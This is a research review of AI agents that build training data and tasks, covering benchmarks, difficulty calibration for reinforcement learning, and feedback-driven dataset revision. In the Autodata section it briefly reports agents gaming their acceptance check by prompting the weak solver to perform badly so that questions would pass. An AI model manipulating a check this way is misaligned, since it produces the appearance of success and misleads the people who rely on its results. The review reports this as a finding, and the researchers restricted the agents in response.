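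The questions and answers that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch were still less varied than the human ones, although the questions were about as difficult, as judged by the older model GPT-4o. The lack of variety matters most if later models are trained on the output of earlier ones.

Newer models may not have overcome these problems. *ANDES* (2026), which presents a tool for generating training data, says that even Claude Opus 4.7 struggles to balance data from different sources and control their quality. But this claim is the paper's argument for building the tool, so it isn't neutral evidence.

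### Turning textbooks into questions and answers

Agents did much worse when they had plenty of source material but no description of the target. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents textbooks on mathematics, science, finance, law and medicine, and a sample of web pages for general knowledge. They asked the agents to turn these into varied, accurate question-and-answer pairs, but didn't tell them about the tests or give them any feedback from training.

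The study compared twelve ways of making the data. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked as agents in Claude Code. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for a seventh agent. Three models wrote pairs from excerpts of the books without using tools. The last two methods used DataFlow, from the same group. One was a ready-made pipeline, and in the other GPT-4o assembled a pipeline from DataFlow's parts.

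Liang and colleagues trained two base models on each dataset together with Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and answers. They compared the results with those from training on Dolly-15k alone, so any drop must come from adding the generated data.

| Subject | Llama-3.1-8B: Dolly alone | With generated data | Datasets that helped | Qwen2.5-7B: Dolly alone | With generated data | Datasets that helped |
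|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.7 | 5.8 to 11.0 | 0 of 12 | 23.6 | 17.8 to 25.5 | 5 of 12 |
| Science | 13.2 | 3.1 to 9.3 | 0 of 12 | 27.9 | 19.8 to 26.8 | 0 of 12 |
| General knowledge | 67.1 | 47.4 to 52.9 | 0 of 12 | 77.7 | 75.9 to 78.2 | 5 of 12 |
| Finance | 15.1 | 27.4 to 36.5 | 12 of 12 | 57.8 | 41.9 to 64.8 | 2 of 12 |
| Law | 69.5 | 69.8 to 76.4 | 12 of 12 | 74.5 | 56.5 to 77.2 | 7 of 12 |
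| Medicine | 20.4 | 29.9 to 36.1 | 12 of 12 | 36.3 | 29.1 to 43.8 | 3 of 12 |

The generated data helped in 58 of the 144 comparisons. In science, it lowered the average score every time, whichever method had produced it.

Some of the gains may not reflect new knowledge. After training on Dolly alone, Llama scored 12.6% on a set of multiple-choice accounting questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was probably failing to give usable answers, and training on almost any set of questions and answers might have helped with that.

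The methods also produced from 12,000 to 849,000 pairs in total, and the number of pairs predicted the results poorly. The Gemini agent wrote only 465 medical pairs, which gave Qwen its best medical score, 43.8. It wrote 389 legal pairs, and Qwen's law score fell from 74.5 to 56.5. It is surprising that so few examples had such an effect beside the 15,000 in Dolly. The study reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

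No type of method was best in every subject. The DataFlow pipeline that GPT-4o assembled produced the best finance data for both target models, beating agents that used much newer models, but the same method gave Llama its lowest science score. The researchers' detailed instructions told the agent which kinds of question to write, what to reject and how to track the material it had covered. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, these instructions raised Qwen's finance score from 41.9 to 55.5 and its law score from 57.0 to 73.6, but lowered its medical score from 40.5 to 30.2. These mixed results are a reason not to read too much into GPT-5.2's win over DataFlow in science.

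Lack of feedback alone may not explain the poor results, because the one-shot agents of Luo and colleagues received no training feedback either, and their data usually helped. Those agents, however, knew the task and the exact form of the answers. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the target models and the training, but the contrast suggests that an agent needs a precise task specification more than it needs a large amount of source material.

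### Can a model predict whether a dataset will help?

An agent could avoid much of this damage if it could recognise harmful data before training on them. Liang and colleagues tested 18 scoring functions that might do this. Some use a language model to rate quality, and others measure variety or how predictable the text is. The researchers didn't ask a chat model or an agent to forecast the results, so the test covers only part of the question.

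For each subject, they took between 8 and 14 existing public datasets, trained three base models on each, and measured how closely each function's scores tracked the resulting accuracy. Their own function, the Distributional Alignment Score, was the most reliable. It measures how much a dataset resembles a trusted reference dataset on the same subject. To compare the two, it uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

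Let a and a′ stand for examples from the candidate dataset, and b and b′ for examples from the reference. The similarity of two texts is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for distant ones. The distance between the datasets is then

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b),

where MMD stands for "maximum mean discrepancy". If the datasets have the same distribution, texts from different datasets are on average as similar as texts from the same one, and the result is zero. The alignment score is −MMD, so a higher score means a closer match.

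The average correlation with accuracy after training was 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine, 0.72 in science and 0.68 in general knowledge. It was weak in finance (0.18) and law (0.36). Other functions did well in one subject and poorly in another. For example, a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, had a correlation of 0.79 in mathematics but 0.27 in medicine.

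The strong correlations are less useful to an agent than they look. Liang and colleagues deliberately mixed relevant datasets with irrelevant ones. Of the ten datasets for mathematics, three were about mathematics and seven were general collections. A function can do well on such a mixture just by detecting the subject. An agent usually has to choose between two drafts on the same subject, perhaps one with correct answers and one with subtle errors, and this test doesn't show that similarity to a reference would help. The method also needs a good reference dataset, which an agent starting from a description doesn't have. For now, the only dependable check is to train a model on the data.

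### What a few good examples add

A few examples can make the target much clearer. DataEvolver, which revises its pipeline until the output resembles 20 good examples, also works without training feedback. Deng and colleagues tested it with three target models on seven benchmarks covering instruction following, science questions, mathematics and database queries. Models trained on its data scored about 10 points higher than those trained on the raw data, on average across all settings.

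Part of this gain comes from the poor state of the raw data. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 raw examples reduced its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 65.4% to 55.7%, while training on the prepared data raised it to 73.4%. The raw records often give only the correct option, while the prepared ones add a short explanation in a consistent format. Preparation made little difference where the raw data already worked well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.4% with the raw data and 89.3% with the prepared data.

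Having good examples matters more to the system than having exactly 20. When it received five examples instead of 20, its accuracy with Llama fell from 67.7% to 65.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by less than two points on the other six benchmarks. Changing which 20 examples it received made little difference.

DataEvolver also checks a pipeline before running it. It looks for steps that need information no earlier step provides, steps whose inputs and outputs don't fit together, and parts that aren't connected. Over ten trials on MATH, the full system had no such faults. It had 32 without the stage that repairs individual steps and 17 without the feedback from trial output. These checks address the same kind of failure as the debug and repair operations that Luo and colleagues gave their agents.

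In all three studies, getting software to produce correctly formatted data was much easier than getting it to produce data that improve a model. Human guidance about the target often made a large difference, whether it came as a description, seed questions, written instructions or finished examples. But GPT-5.2's finance results and Opus 4.6's medical results show that such guidance can make the data worse, so the trained model still needs to be tested, even when the guidance comes from an expert.

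### Better demonstrations from the same teacher

Most of the agents in these studies are several generations old. The newest evidence comes from *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-6 Astra in Codex. *AutoMaster* gave the agent 1,000 existing tasks per subject, so the agent didn't start from a description alone, but it controlled how the teacher produced the examples.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, worked through tasks in a terminal, searched the web or wrote software, and the target model learned from recordings of the teacher's work. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, read these recordings and looked for bad habits, even in successful attempts. In one illustration, the teacher has to fix a program that sometimes freezes when several workers run in parallel, and it tests its fix only with the usual four workers. The agent then writes an instruction that leads the teacher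 to test other numbers of workers too. After trying out such instructions, the agent chose 512 recordings for training and had five rounds to improve the selection.

Chen and colleagues compared the agent's recordings with 512 randomly chosen successful recordings made without the extra instructions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a terminal, the random recordings raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 25.5% to 26.6%, while the agent's recordings raised it to 35.6%. The agent's data did better in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 1.4 to 9.0 points. The smallest advantage, in software writing, is well within the variation between test runs.

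A successful recording is therefore not necessarily a good example, just as correct formatting was not enough in the earlier studies. It is less clear how much each part of the agent's work contributed. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 22.5% with random recordings and 28.1% with the full method. But it scored below the random baseline when the agent wrote instructions without choosing the recordings (20.2%) or chose recordings without writing instructions (17.6%). The two parts may depend on each other, or results may vary a good deal between training runs. The reported error margins don't include that variation, because they come from testing each trained model three times.

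## Can agents write tasks of the right difficulty?

For reinforcement learning, an agent has to write tasks with a verifier instead of example answers. Even a clear and correct task can be useless if the target model always solves it or never does.

### Why a task has to be solvable, but only sometimes

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the target model has a pass rate of p on some task. The average reward is p. A success is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it, so the variance across attempts is

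p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows why this matters for learning. The model attempts a task several times, say eight, and each attempt gets a weight:

weight = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the task has no effect on the model.

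Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the size of the update from one task is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of G attempts succeed. This factor is 0.5 for four successes in eight, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or eight. The chance that all the attempts agree is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which rises quickly towards the extremes:

| True pass rate | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all agree |
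|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Bay and Yearick calculated that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates.

Training experiments support the theory. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) had small models try several times as many maths questions as they needed for training, then trained them only on those with the highest p(1 − p). In five combinations of training method and dataset, the models matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and their final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the extra attempts take time too.

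Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, found a similar benefit for agents that repair software. The researchers restarted the model partway through a successful attempt when most attempts at a task failed, and partway through a failed attempt when most succeeded. This moved pass rates towards 50%. One model reached roughly the best score of ordinary training in about half the usual time, and another did so in about two thirds.

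All of this applies when a model learns from its own attempts and each attempt gets a reward of 0 or 1. A task that the model never solves can still be useful for supervised fine-tuning if a stronger model supplies the solution. Some newer methods, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews, also extract a weak training signal from groups of attempts that all get the same reward.

Developers therefore set different cutoffs for difficulty. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a training run that kept questions the model solved in one to six of eight attempts. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes one that also included tasks with a pass rate of zero. Whatever the cutoff, the right tasks change during training, because the model improves and starts to solve tasks that were once hard for it.

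### How AutoDataBench scores a task

In *AutoDataBench*, Haotian Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write tasks that meet such a requirement. They judged each task by itself, as a company buying training data would, without training any models. Yujie Luo and colleagues are a different team, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same name for another benchmark, which trains models on the agents' data.

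They chose 24 original tasks, eight from each of three suites: Terminal-Bench (terminal work and software), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) and AutomationBench (office work across several applications). The target model, deepseek-v4-pro, attempted each original six times. Another model, claude-opus-5, read the records of these attempts and wrote a hidden list of behaviours that a new task should provoke, about five per original. One behaviour is settling a conflict between two sources by comparing their dates, without checking whether one explicitly replaces the other.

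The agent then has 45 minutes to write one new task, with instructions, a working environment and a verifier. It sees the original and the six attempts, but not the hidden list. It knows the required pass rate and may run the target model on its drafts. When it has finished, the target model attempts the new task six times, and claude-opus-5 judges the result. The score is

score = gate × difficulty × quality.

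The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects and 1 otherwise. The defects include a verifier that doesn't check the answer, an answer the solver can find without doing the work, a task nobody can solve, and a copy of the original with new names and numbers. Model developers screen for similar defects. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing tasks whose answer the model could guess from the prompt or whose verifier checked for requirements that weren't in the instructions.

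A task's difficulty score is 1 if the target model's pass rate is between 0.125 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. With six attempts, a score of 1 means the model succeeded one to four times.

Quality measures how many of the N listed behaviours the new task provoked:

quality = min(1, behaviours provoked / (0.6 × N, rounded up)).

A task needs to provoke only three of the five behaviours to earn full marks for them. Haotian Luo and colleagues don't require all five because, in an early run, every task that provoked all five was a copy of the original. A task that passes the gate, falls within the difficulty band and provokes two behaviours scores 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. The same task would score 0 if the target model solved it in all six attempts.

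### What the agents achieved in 45 minutes

Each agent wrote two tasks per original, 48 in all.

| Agent | Score | Tasks in the band | Of those, passed the gate | Quality of those that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | 0.184 | 21% | 9 of 10 | 0.97 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.177 | 21% | 10 of 10 | 0.83 |
| qwen3.8-max | 0.139 | 15% | 7 of 7 | 0.95 |
| glm-5.3 | 0.130 | 22% | 9 of 10 | 0.70 |
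| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.097 | 25% | 5 of 12 | 0.93 |

No agent scored above 0.20 out of 1, mainly because 75% to 85% of the tasks fell outside the target difficulty band. The ranking of agents is unreliable because each produced only five to ten usable tasks and the order changed completely from suite to suite. Qwen3.8-max, for example, came first on Terminal-Bench but scored zero on AutomationBench.

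Haotian Luo and colleagues conclude from the high quality scores that agents can read a model's record and aim a task at its behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Full marks require only 60% of the list, and a behaviour counts if the target model faced the relevant decision, even if it decided correctly. The researchers also found from the agents' working records that the behaviour an agent said it was aiming at was often missing from the finished task, which earned its marks from behaviours the agent hadn't targeted.

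### The pull towards copying

An agent can write a task that still tests the target model's weaknesses by keeping it close to the original. If the target model sometimes solved the original, a near copy will probably fall in the band too. But near copies fail the gate. Deepseek-v4-pro, which was writing tasks for itself as the target model, is the clearest example. It put the most tasks in the band, 12 of 48, but seven of those 12 failed the gate. Writing a task less like the original avoids this problem, but the agent then loses its best clue to how difficult the new task will be.

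An agent can satisfy both demands by keeping the setting and adding a new decision. In one original AutomationBench task, the model has to find an email from a particular customer and post a summary to a Slack channel. The target model solved it in all six attempts. Kimi-k3 kept the email and Slack tools but wrote a task about an engineer starting a morning shift. The model has to read ten overnight alerts and work out which critical incidents are still open, accounting for later emails that close earlier incidents. The target model solved this version in two of six attempts. None of the agents used this approach consistently.

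More often, the agents misjudged what makes a task hard. They added steps and tightened tolerances, whereas the original task had required judgement. Sometimes an agent added a condition that would make the target model fail, then stated it in the instructions to be fair, which made the task easy again.

The agents also measured difficulty badly. An agent would run the target model once, make a large change based on the result, and submit the new version without testing it. Many spent most of the session reading old attempts and left testing to the last few minutes. Some tasks take too long to test fully. One of the original science tasks, about finding a low-energy state of a quantum magnet, gives the solver five hours, so an agent with 45 minutes can't watch one full attempt at a similar task.

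### Why more time helped

Haotian Luo and colleagues ran kimi-k3 again with 180 minutes per task, and its overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It improved on all three suites, from 0.31 to 0.56 on AutomationBench, from 0.06 to 0.44 on Terminal-Bench and from 0.18 to 0.62 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

Longer sessions produced usable tasks more often because more of their tasks had the right difficulty. The published times per session and per usable task imply that about 60% of the longer sessions produced a usable task, compared with 19% of the shorter ones. Every task in the difficulty band also passed the gate, so roughly 60% must have landed in the band, up from 21%. Quality was already close to its maximum. An agent with more time can test a draft, change it and test it again, and there is no good substitute for this. *Tmax* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote terminal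 tasks at planned levels of difficulty, but every attempt still failed on roughly 40% of them.

The longer runs also used the maximum reasoning setting, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the extra time alone, and kimi-k3 was the only agent tested this way. Haotian Luo and colleagues treat the result as evidence that scores go up, not as a measurement of how much. The cost per usable task stayed almost the same, so the longer runs were no more efficient.

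### How noisy six attempts are

Six attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/6), or about 0.2. The chance that a task lands in the band is the chance of one to four successes:

P(in band) = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p⁵(1 − p) − p⁶.

A task with a true pass rate of 0.9 is too easy, but it still lands in the band of one to four successes in six attempts about 11% of the time. Its chance of five successes is 0.354, its chance of six is 0.531, and its chance of none is negligible. Good tasks also sometimes miss the band. A task with a true pass rate of 0.5 misses 12.5% of the time, and one at the best possible rate, about 0.4, misses about 9% of the time. A perfect agent would therefore average about 0.91 rather than 1.

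Luck could also explain much of what the agents achieved in 45 minutes. If every task had a true pass rate of only 0.05, 26% would still have a measured pass rate inside the band, slightly more than the best agent managed. The agents may therefore have hit the right difficulty even less often than their scores suggest. The 60% in the longer sessions is harder to explain by luck, because a task with a true pass rate outside the band is measured inside it at most 55% of the time, and usually far less.

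### Autodata: a loop that tests every question

Researchers at Meta got better results by building the testing into the procedure. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a main agent directs four other models. (It is unrelated to the *AutoData* of Meng and colleagues, which selects pretraining text.) A challenger reads a source document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of weighted marking criteria. A weak solver, which is the target model, and a strong solver each try the question several times, and a verifier, here a language model, marks their answers. The strong solver's success suggests that the question has a findable answer. If the scores don't meet the requirements, the main agent explains what went wrong and the challenger tries again.

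The first experiment used computer science papers as the documents. Kimi-K2.6 was the main agent and challenger, Qwen3.5-4B the weak solver, and Qwen3.5-397B the strong solver. A question was accepted if the strong solver scored at least 65%, the weak solver scored less than 50%, and the gap between them was at least 20 points. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of failed rounds failed because the question was too easy. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, of which 1,300 passed a final quality check.

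Kulikov and colleagues compared these with questions from CoT Self-Instruct, a descendant of Self-Instruct in which a model reasons step by step before writing a question, but the question isn't tested on a solver. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 1,300 questions of each kind and tested it on 100 unseen questions of each kind.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-4B | Score on CoT Self-Instruct questions | Score on Autodata questions |
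|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| CoT Self-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Autodata | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The Autodata model scored higher even on the other method's questions. However, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, gave the rewards during training and marked the final tests, so part of the gain may come from learning to give answers that Kimi scores highly.

The second experiment, on legal documents, is more convincing because it used an outside test, PRBench-Legal, and a second marker, GPT-5. The one-shot questions were too hard: the weak solver averaged 16%, and on many questions nearly all its attempts scored zero. The loop raised this average to 28% and increased the typical spread between attempts at the same question from 7.9 to 12.6 points, but it narrowed the gap between the solvers from 56 points to 42. Kulikov and colleagues conclude that questions should be "just right" for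 the model rather than as challenging as possible, which agrees with the theory.

When GPT-5 graded the answers, the target model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on 2,800 one-shot questions, and 0.441 after training on 2,800 questions from the loop. The untrained 397-billion-parameter model scored 0.404. Some of the loop's advantage may come from format, because the loop also shortened the questions from about 1,570 characters to 900, closer to the short questions in PRBench-Legal.

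The gain was much smaller in the third experiment, which used math and physics problems. On an outside benchmark of 2,113 problems, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1% after training on existing CoT Self-Instruct problems and to 51.5% after training on Autodata's. On the questions written by the loop, about half of the newly correct answers were correct because the model no longer ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

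None of the three comparisons separates the effect of the agent's revisions from the effect of simple filtering. The one-shot questions were not filtered for difficulty, although a developer could produce many of them, test them all and keep the suitable ones. In the legal experiment, the judge rated about 46% of the one-shot questions medium or high in suitability for GRPO. Keeping only those would have left roughly 2,600 questions, almost as many as the loop produced. The judge rated 52% of the loop's questions high, compared with 5% of the one-shot questions, but only a training run could show how much that difference matters.

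### Improving the agent that writes the questions

Autodata also has an outer loop that rewrites the agent's instructions. Kimi-K2.6 reads records of failed questions, diagnoses a common fault and edits the instructions. The new version stays in the pool only if it produces more acceptable questions than the version it was edited from, on a separate set of papers. The edits included requiring questions that nobody could answer without reading the paper, banning background text that gives away the paper's solution, and removing negative marks from the rubrics.

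Over 233 rounds, the share of questions that met the requirements rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. Meta's April 2026 post on Autodata reported a rise from 12.8% to 42.4% over the same number of rounds. The later figures come from sessions of up to six hours, which may explain some of the difference. The final share was measured on the same validation papers used to choose the instructions, so 79.6% is probably a little too high. Kulikov and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved agent's questions, so this experiment doesn't show that its data became more useful.

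An agent can also meet such requirements without improving the question. In some runs, the agents widened the gap by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. Kulikov and colleagues responded by restricting what the agents could do.

### How the two results fit together

Haotian Luo and colleagues found that agents mostly fail at this, while Kulikov and colleagues trained better models on what agents wrote, but the two groups gave their agents different jobs. An AutoDataBench agent has to build an environment and a reliable verifier, and every task it submits counts. Autodata's agents write a question with a rubric, and the system discards whatever fails. Even with repeated attempts, the system found acceptable questions for only about 28% of the computer science papers and 36% of the legal documents.

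People also designed Autodata's loop, which accepts a question only after both solvers have tried it. The agents in AutoDataBench could have worked the same way, but they often skipped the final test. Together with kimi-k3's improvement at 180 minutes, this suggests that agents can already write tasks of suitable difficulty if they measure the difficulty and have enough attempts. But they predict difficulty poorly and don't reliably choose to measure it.

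Executable tasks themselves don't seem to be the obstacle. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated 250 tool-use tasks and checked them by running a solver. Only 35 failed the difficulty filter, which required a pass rate above 0 and below 0.8, a somewhat wider band than AutoDataBench's. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) extends Autodata's approach to conversations with a simulated user and scores them with executable verifiers.

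It is still unclear whether a task that passes all these checks fixes the weakness it was meant to address. AutoDataBench's quality score is based on the assumption that it does, which Haotian Luo and colleagues say is untested. Autodata's training runs show that whole sets of suitable questions can help, but they don't show that any single question fixed a particular weakness. Foster and colleagues found that training on highly learnable questions doesn't always improve results on new ones. A direct test would train one copy of the target model on tasks that provoke a certain mistake and another on equally difficult tasks that don't, then count how often each copy makes that mistake on new tasks.

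## Do agents improve the data when they see how the trained model performs?

Kimi-k3 wrote better tasks when it had time to test them, and agents ought to build better datasets when they can test those too. In experiments by Yujie Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.2's data added about three more points when GPT-5.2 could see the trained model's scores and failed answers. Two newer benchmarks give stronger agents the same kind of feedback and record every attempt, which makes it possible to measure how often revisions help.

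### Four agents and one target model

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with either Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex with either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same. A different team wrote *AutoData*, the study of pretraining text.

The target model was always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open base model. For each of six benchmarks, the agent received a description of the test, public source material and information about the model's failures. The agent decided what data to make, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the reasoning and example solutions for every agent. A shared service then trained the original model on the data with LoRA, tested it, and returned the score with records of the model's attempts. The agent could also choose some training settings within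 fixed limits, so runs differed mainly, but not only, in their data.

Each run had up to 16 hours and a training budget of $500. At the end, the agent chose one checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model), and the researchers tested it again.

| Final score | Untrained | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 46% | 35% | 33% | 42% |
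| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% | 56% | 52% | 65% | 64% |
| AIME 2026 | 30% | 41% | 49% | 53% | 33% |

The three SWE-bench tests ask for repairs to real software, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME is the mathematics competition.

Twenty of the 24 final models beat the base model. The largest gains in software and terminal work started from very low scores, and the base model probably learned from Opus 4.8's examples how to work with tools at all. On GPQA, where the base model already scored 61%, two agents made it worse and the best gain was four points. No agent led on every benchmark, and one run per combination is too few to rank the agents reliably.

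### How often a revision helped

Runs had between 2 and 15 usable attempts, with a median of 4.5. A later attempt scored higher than the first in 14 of the 24 runs, which Meng and colleagues count as evidence that agents can refine their data from feedback. But an agent that learned nothing would do about as well. If every attempt in a run is equally likely to score highest, the first of n attempts has a 1/n chance of being the best. Half of the runs had at least five attempts and the rest had two to four, so, leaving ties aside, a later attempt would beat the first by chance in at least 65% of runs, or nearly 16 of the 24. Evidence of learning therefore has to come from the size of particular gains.

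Only one of the 24 runs ended on a new best score. In the other 23, the agent continued after its best attempt, and the final score was lower than the best in 18 and equal to it in five. Steady progress would have produced many more runs that ended on a new best. But an agent that stops after a disappointing attempt won't end on a new best either, even if its earlier revisions were good.

Some of the drops are also small enough to be noise. Each chosen checkpoint was tested twice on the same tasks, and on GPQA, AIME and Terminal-Bench the two scores differed by 3.9 points on average. Sonnet 5's chosen GPQA checkpoint scored 64% on the first test and 52% on the second.

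### A late jump and a small drop

Sonnet 5's run on AIME shows the clearest gain. None of its first eight usable attempts scored above 15%, half the untrained model's score, so training on the data was making the model worse. The ninth attempt scored 55% and the tenth 55.8%. Later attempts scored between 47.5% and 55.8%, and the chosen checkpoint scored 49.2% when the researchers retested it.

A 40-point jump is far too large to be luck. Meng and colleagues think the agent had switched to a different kind of data after many small revisions, though they can't tell which part of the change mattered. More than a third of the jump came from the training no longer damaging the model.

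In GPT-5.6 Sol's run on Terminal-Bench, the first attempt failed without a score. The next dataset led to 7 solved tasks out of 89, and a more focused one led to 14. The agent then changed the data to teach the model when to stop working, and the model solved 12. The two-task drop is weak evidence about which dataset was better, because the checkpoint that had solved 14 tasks solved 18 in its second test.

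### Four habits of the stronger runs

Meng and colleagues also read the run records and coded each attempt by the weakness the agent had diagnosed, the sources and checks it used, and the form of its examples. In the stronger runs, the agent correctly identified what the target model was bad at. In the AIME run, the agent spent eight attempts on small changes before it correctly identified a weakness.

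In stronger runs, agents also checked their examples against something outside the model's own judgement. They kept AIME solutions whose answers agreed with one another, and only those software repair attempts that succeeded when executed.

The training examples in these runs resembled the behaviour being tested. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol began with examples of successful repairs, and the trained model scored 3%. It then added examples of reviewing, checking and submitting the changes, and the score rose to 8%. The score was 7% with artificial examples of the final step and 9% with real submissions from successful attempts. These differences amount to only one or two tasks each. One difference on SWE-bench Verified was much larger. The model scored 39% when trained only on final actions and 8% when trained on every turn.

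Finally, the stronger runs kept their best checkpoint and went back to it when a revision failed.

These observations come from individual cases, and the training settings often changed along with the data. They are plausible as advice, but Meng and colleagues didn't test whether an agent that follows them does better. The researchers did test whether more reasoning helps. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 built a training set of 149 recordings at maximum effort and 50 at a lower setting. Its best score during the run was 49% at maximum effort and 44% at the lower setting, and its final scores were 52% and 35%, respectively. With one run at each setting, it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the extra effort.

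### Kimi K2.6 tries to improve itself

A separate experiment came closer to self-improvement. Kimi K2.6 was both the agent, running in Claude Code, and the target model, though Opus 4.8 still wrote the example solutions. Unlike the base model in the main study, Kimi K2.6 had already been post-trained, and it solved 33% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks without any further training.

The agent made seven attempts:

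| Attempt | Data and training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 recordings of successful repairs, 1,000 steps planned at a high learning rate | none, stopped at step 679 |
| 2 | The same recipe, cut to 200 steps | 8% |
| 3 | 300 short recordings built from known correct repairs | 10% |
| 4 | Longer recordings with more steps, gentler training | 21% |
| 5 | Ten of the untrained model's own successes | 16% |
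| 6 | One example of 39 tokens, one step, a negligible learning rate | 22% |
| 7 | 300 recordings again, with tool calls in a standard form | 21% |

After the second attempt, the agent found that its own converter had a bug that dropped the results of tool calls, so the model had learned from conversations in which its tool calls returned nothing. Fixing the bug and training more gently brought the score to 21%. In the sixth attempt, the agent tested whether training itself was harming the model by training so lightly that the model should hardly change. This attempt scored highest, and the agent chose it as the final result.

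The agent debugged its pipeline competently but never found data that improved the model. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model was already too capable for data of this quality to help.

The sixth attempt also raises a doubt about the comparison. It hardly changed the model, which should therefore have scored about 33%, not 22%. Chance could explain the difference, since each score is based on 100 tasks, but that would take a fair amount of bad luck. The way the service ran the trained checkpoints may also have lowered their scores. If so, the agent's data should be compared against 22%, and the best of it had no measurable effect.

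### Five subjects at once

Developers rarely want a model that is better at one test and worse at everything else, so *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at the same time. The name refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better in at least one respect and worse in none.

The agents tested were Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open harness CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They prepared data for three base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, Ministral-3-3B and Olmo-3-7B. Each run had five rounds. In each round, the agent searched the public site Hugging Face for datasets, downloaded the ones it wanted and selected up to 40,000 examples for training. It could start training from the original model or from any checkpoint from an earlier round.

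Afterwards the agent saw the scores in all five subjects and the model's answers to each question, but not the correct answers. It wrote its conclusions in a notes file, and the software checked every score change cited there against the recorded scores. The final results come from held-out questions.

At the checkpoint with the best feedback score, the average held-out score over all subjects and target models rose by 2.3 points for Claude Code and 0.6 for Codex, and fell by 0.3 for CheetahClaw. Wang and colleagues also report relative gains of 9.2%, 3.1% and 2.9%, respectively. CheetahClaw's relative gain is positive despite the drop in points because a gain of a few points is a large percentage when the starting score is low.

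One run of Claude Code on Ministral shows how gains in one subject can come with losses in another. The table gives the change in score from the original model on the held-out questions, in points.

| Round | Trained from | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original model | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 |
| 2 | round 1 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
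| 3 | round 1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
| 4 | round 3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 |
| 5 | original model | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 |

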